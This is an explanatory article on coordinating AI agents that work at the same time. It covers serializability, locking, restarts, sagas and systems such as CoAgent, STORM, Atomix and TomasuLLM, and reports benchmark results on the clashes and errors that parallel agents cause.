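For their CoAgent paper, Lyu and colleagues recorded such a case on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers that runs an organisation's services. Each service runs from an image, a packaged version of its software.

1. An update has put a faulty image on three services, one of them called geo. Agent A has to find and repair every affected service. It lists what is on the cluster and finds the three.
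2. Agent B has to prepare a canary for geo, a trial copy that will later handle a small share of users' requests. At 4.5 seconds, B looks up geo's image and gets the faulty one.
3. At 6.1 seconds, B creates the canary with that image.
4. At 8.2 seconds, A repairs the three services on its list.

Both agents report success, but the canary still has the faulty image. A's closing check listed the canary, but A judged it outside the task. No alarm goes off because the canary receives no traffic until the release sends users to it.

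A commit guard on B's action would not have helped, because when B created the canary, geo's image was still the one B had read, and any check would have passed. The image changed two seconds later. A guard on A's repairs would have caught the problem only if it checked the whole list of services, not just the three A was changing.

### As if one had worked after the other

A run of several agents is serializable if its result is one they could have produced by working one after another, in some order. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had gone first, A would have found four faulty services instead of three. The canary ends up with the right image in both orders, so the actual run was not serializable. (The property rules out only mistakes that come from working at the same time. An agent that would have failed alone can still fail.)

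Some systems try to prevent clashes by giving each agent its own files to write. The two agents on the cluster already followed this rule, since A changed only existing services and B only created a new one, but the fault was in what they read. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. One agent writes `main.py`, which calls a function it has seen in `utils.py`. Another agent, working only on `utils.py`, renames the function. The program no longer runs, even though the agents never wrote to the same file.

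Giving each agent a private copy of the code and merging the copies later has the same weakness. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example in which one agent speeds up a shop by caching recent prices, and changes the update function to clear the cache. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing straight to the database, without clearing the cache. The two changes merge without conflict, but the shop can then go on showing a price of 100 when the database has 80.

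Xia and colleagues built 36 tasks around real functions from Django, a toolkit for building websites. A script changed how a function is called while an agent, working from the old version, wrote code that used it. In 105 of 108 runs, the combined code failed tests that each change had passed alone. When agents redid 417 pairs of real Django pull requests, only one of 834 runs showed such a failure. The real changes had been through review, which may have made them compatible, and the pairs were chosen because they merged cleanly. The true rate for unreviewed work is probably between these two rates.

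Agents do worse when two requests call for conflicting changes to the same code. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of such requests and checked that one program could satisfy both. Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both in 62% of cases when a single agent received both requests, but in only 16% when two agents received one each. Telling the agents about each other made little difference, and letting them message each other recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents usually wrote about the right things, but they read messages too late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it.

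### Waiting and starting again

Agents that take turns avoid these clashes but lose the benefit of working in parallel. *Claim Plane* (2026) tests a program that decides, before two agents write anything, whether they may work at the same time. Agents attempted 15 pairs of conflicting tasks three times each. Uncoordinated agents passed 3 of the 45 runs, while agents under the program passed 27, the same as when they always took turns. The program had made them take turns in all 45 runs. It also did so in 42 of 45 runs on harmless pairs, so it made the agents more reliable by giving up nearly all the parallel work.

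Databases have two classical ways to get serializable results without running transactions one at a time. In two-phase locking, each transaction locks whatever it reads or writes until it finishes. Kung and Robinson's optimistic method instead restarts a transaction if something it read has changed. Both work well when a transaction lasts milliseconds, but an agent would hold its locks for minutes, and a restart would throw away minutes of reasoning. Agents also read far more than they need, so they would lock more items, and more changes could force a restart.

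Lyu and colleagues tried both methods on the cluster. With locks, A's lock on the list of services stopped B from adding the canary, while B's lock on geo stopped A from repairing it. Neither agent could continue (a deadlock), so the system cancelled B's work, and B had to wait for A to finish before starting again. With restarts, B began by examining the whole cluster, so each of A's three repairs changed something B had read. The system discarded about 32 seconds of B's work, although only the image was wrong.

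In practice, a live cluster also cannot keep an agent's changes private until the agent finishes, or roll them back if it must start again, as a database can for a transaction. And an agent often has to see the effect of one change before it can choose the next. According to He and Yu, an agent may also note "order placed" as soon as it submits an order, and still treat the order as placed after the database has cancelled the transaction.

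These costs depend on how often agents collide. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, found that locking raised costs by a factor of at most 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Checking for changes at the end increased token use by about 8% on one workload and not measurably on the others. Without protection, agents produced results from outdated data in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions on three workloads, but Khan designed the first and last as extremes. Khan also reproduced a real fault where one write silently erased another in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance.

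A less wasteful kind of restart rejects one write and keeps the rest of the agent's work. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents STORM, a system that does this for agents editing the same files. If any file changes after an agent has read it, STORM rejects the agent's next write and returns the current text with a list of what is out of date. The agent keeps its earlier reasoning and revises the edit. It also gets a short reservation on the file, so that two agents can't keep invalidating each other's edits forever.

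On a benchmark of 16 software libraries, STORM with Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 82.5% of a library's tests on average, compared with 63.8% for agents with private copies and 66.4% for a single agent. With two other models, STORM again beat private copies but scored slightly below the single agent. It still passed more tests in total with all three models, because it gained most on the largest libraries. STORM checks the version of everything an agent has read, so even harmless changes block writes, but here the agent only has to revise one edit after a needless block.

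### Telling the agent what changed

CoAgent, Lyu and colleagues' own system, relies on something a database transaction can't do. A language model can work out whether a change matters to its plan and which steps it affects. On the cluster, this worked as follows:

1. Before the agents start, CoAgent gives them a fixed order, here A and then B. The result should match what they would have produced in that order.
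2. Both agents work at once, and their changes take effect immediately. Every tool call goes through CoAgent and declares what it reads and what it changes.
3. At 15.7 seconds, A repairs geo. CoAgent's records show that B has read geo's image, so it adds a notice with the new value to B's prompt.
4. At its next step, B looks at geo again and concludes that the canary's image is wrong but its other settings are fine. It corrects the image with a single command, 6.4 seconds after A's repair.

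The agents have a fixed order, and notices go only from earlier agents to later ones. Suppose one agent has to set x to half of y, and another has to set y to half of x. If each received notice of the other's changes, both would keep halving their numbers and never finish. With the fixed order, the first agent sets x once, the second sets y to half of the new x, and both stop. For the same reason, an agent's reads leave out changes by later agents.

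Sometimes a later agent changes an item before an earlier agent writes to it, so the changes happen in the wrong order. CoAgent then undoes the later agent's change, makes the earlier one, and either restores the later change or lets the later agent decide whether to repeat it. Before acting, every tool saves what it would need to undo its change. For example, a tool that deletes a database first copies its contents.

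The table shows how long each method took in the cluster example, and its average speed over ten workloads compared with agents that take turns.

| Method | Time on the cluster | Canary correct | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 50.2 seconds | Yes | 1 |
| No coordination | 31.8 seconds | No | about 1.5 |
| Locks | 53.1 seconds | Yes | 1.04 |
| Restarts | 63.7 seconds | Yes | 0.93 |
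| CoAgent | 32.8 seconds | Yes | 1.4 |

Uncoordinated agents reached a correct result in only 13% of trials, while CoAgent's rate of correct results was within 5% of the rate for agents that took turns. CoAgent used 1.15 times as many tokens as taking turns, and restarts used 1.83 times as many. Locks gained almost no speed because they caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial.

The ten workloads come from two benchmarks whose tasks don't interfere with each other, so Lyu and colleagues wrote a second task for each workload that would clash with the first. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but it doesn't show how often agents clash in ordinary work, where locks and restarts would be less wasteful. Each workload had only two agents, and all used the same inexpensive model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

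CoAgent also has to identify what each tool call reads, which is hard when an agent can type any command. Lyu and colleagues report that S-Bus, a system that infers reads from web traffic, could not detect 74% of the reads in one set of coding tasks. In CoAgent, a separate agent builds tools that declare their reads and writes. It built 25 tools over 71 repair tasks. Agents using them solved 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with an ordinary command line. Only one agent at a time was making repairs, so the gain came mainly from the guidance the tools gave.

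### Can the agent judge what matters?

Lyu and colleagues prove that CoAgent's results are serializable, but the proof assumes that an agent always judges a notice correctly. In 5 of their 100 trials, an agent misjudged a notice, and these errors account for the whole shortfall in correctness. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. If an agent receives ten notices that matter during a long task and has a 5% chance of misjudging each, it has a 40% chance of misjudging at least one.

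Other experiments suggest that the content of the notice matters a lot. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, Muku (2026) had one agent change an invoice's amount from dollars to cents while another wrote code that added up invoices. With only a vague warning that a teammate might be editing the file, Claude Opus 4.8 failed all 15 runs, as it did with no warning. When a planner described the exact change beforehand and set the merge order, Opus passed all 15. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 passed only 3 of 5 runs with the same help. The test doesn't separate the effect of the description from that of the planning.

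In Xia and colleagues' Django tasks, an accurate message about the other change rescued 82% of runs, or 93% of those in which the two changes still merged cleanly. The roughly 7% of cleanly merged runs that still failed is close to CoAgent's error rate. In both cases, the agent received a precise and true account of a finished change. The agents in Mediratta and colleagues' study had to write their own messages about unfinished work, and did much worse.

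An error rate of 5% may be acceptable when somebody can repair the result later, but not when the action can't be undone, such as a payment or an email. CoAgent holds back any tool call marked as irreversible until every agent earlier in the order has finished. By then all their notices have arrived, so none of them can later invalidate the waiting agent's reasons. Agents at the end of the order may wait a long time, though. The delay also doesn't help if an agent has wrongly dismissed a notice, so irreversible actions still need a condition check that doesn't depend on the model.

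CoAgent does not order changes that bypass it, so if the colleague with the new job is a person working directly on the system, the clean-up agent gets no notice.

### Undoing and holding back

CoAgent's reversals build on the saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987. A saga splits a long piece of work into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ. Each step takes effect immediately and has a compensating step, C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ, that offsets it. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₁ to offset the completed steps, starting with the most recent. For example, if a travel agent has booked a flight and a hotel but can't book the train, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

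Compensation rarely restores the world exactly. The hotel may keep a fee, and another agent may already have arranged a meeting around the flight. In *SagaLLM*, Chang and Geng (2025) apply sagas to groups of agents and accept that one agent may act on another's step before it is undone. In one of their four test problems, a relative's flight is delayed on the day of a family dinner, and Claude 3.7's revised plan left the oven unattended, which the instructions forbade. SagaLLM addresses such lapses with small checking agents that store the constraints. The tests check whether a model remembers its constraints, so they don't show whether agents can safely change the same records.

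No compensation can recall an email. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, therefore sort actions by whether a system can delay or undo them. Atomix carries out reversible actions immediately but holds an irreversible one until all earlier work on the same items has finished and the whole group of actions is ready to become final. The researchers set up 500 attempts to send an email that should not have gone out:

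| Method | Wrong emails sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Restoring a saved state | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly marked as reversible | 300 |

Two other methods also sent none after the researchers adapted them to the email tool. The last row shows how much the results depend on whoever labels the tools, and CoAgent relies on the same kind of label.

In a combined test with four agents, shared orders and random faults, 84% of runs with Atomix were free of errors, compared with 82% of runs with restarts. That difference could be due to chance. Restarts look much better here than in Lyu and colleagues' tests, probably because this test used a short pause in place of the agents' reasoning, so starting again took little time.

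Mohammadi and colleagues compared Atomix with their own versions of the rival methods, including the saga, rather than with the original systems. Khan places Atomix and SagaLLM on a scale of guarantees without running either, and Lyu and colleagues only discuss them. The evidence for both designs therefore still comes from their developers.

### Working ahead and checking later

An agent can also use the gap to start work before it is clear whether the work will be needed. Processors have done this, called speculative execution, for decades. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to coding agents, which often wait minutes for a test to finish. During the wait, a small model predicts the agent's next tool call, and the software runs that call in a private copy of the files. A second model predicts the result, so that the first can predict further ahead.

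The software uses nothing from the private copy until the main agent asks for that same call. It then checks that every file the call read is unchanged, that it captured the call's output properly, and that the call's changes still apply. If any check fails, the software discards the result and runs the call again. For example, if a syntax check ran early on a file the agent has since edited, the software repeats the syntax check on the new version.

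With speculation, coding agents finished 1.31 times as fast on 100 software repairs and 1.35 times as fast on 28 command-line tasks, and they made progress 1.27 times as fast on 18 very long projects. They solved 41.7% of the repairs with or without it. Yu and colleagues examined 4,010 checks and found none that had accepted a wrong result, which puts the true rate of wrong acceptances below 0.075% with 95% confidence. They also planted 20 hidden dependencies, such as a file that appears only after a program has looked for it, and the software caught all of them. But only one agent worked on each set of files, so the tests don't show how much early work other agents would spoil.

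Each second saved takes about 2.1 seconds of extra computation, because the agent accepts only 42% of the guesses. The software never runs an irreversible call early, nor one whose inputs it can't trace, such as a query to a remote service. It would therefore save the clean-up agent little time if the job list is on another server, because neither the look-up nor the deletion could run early.
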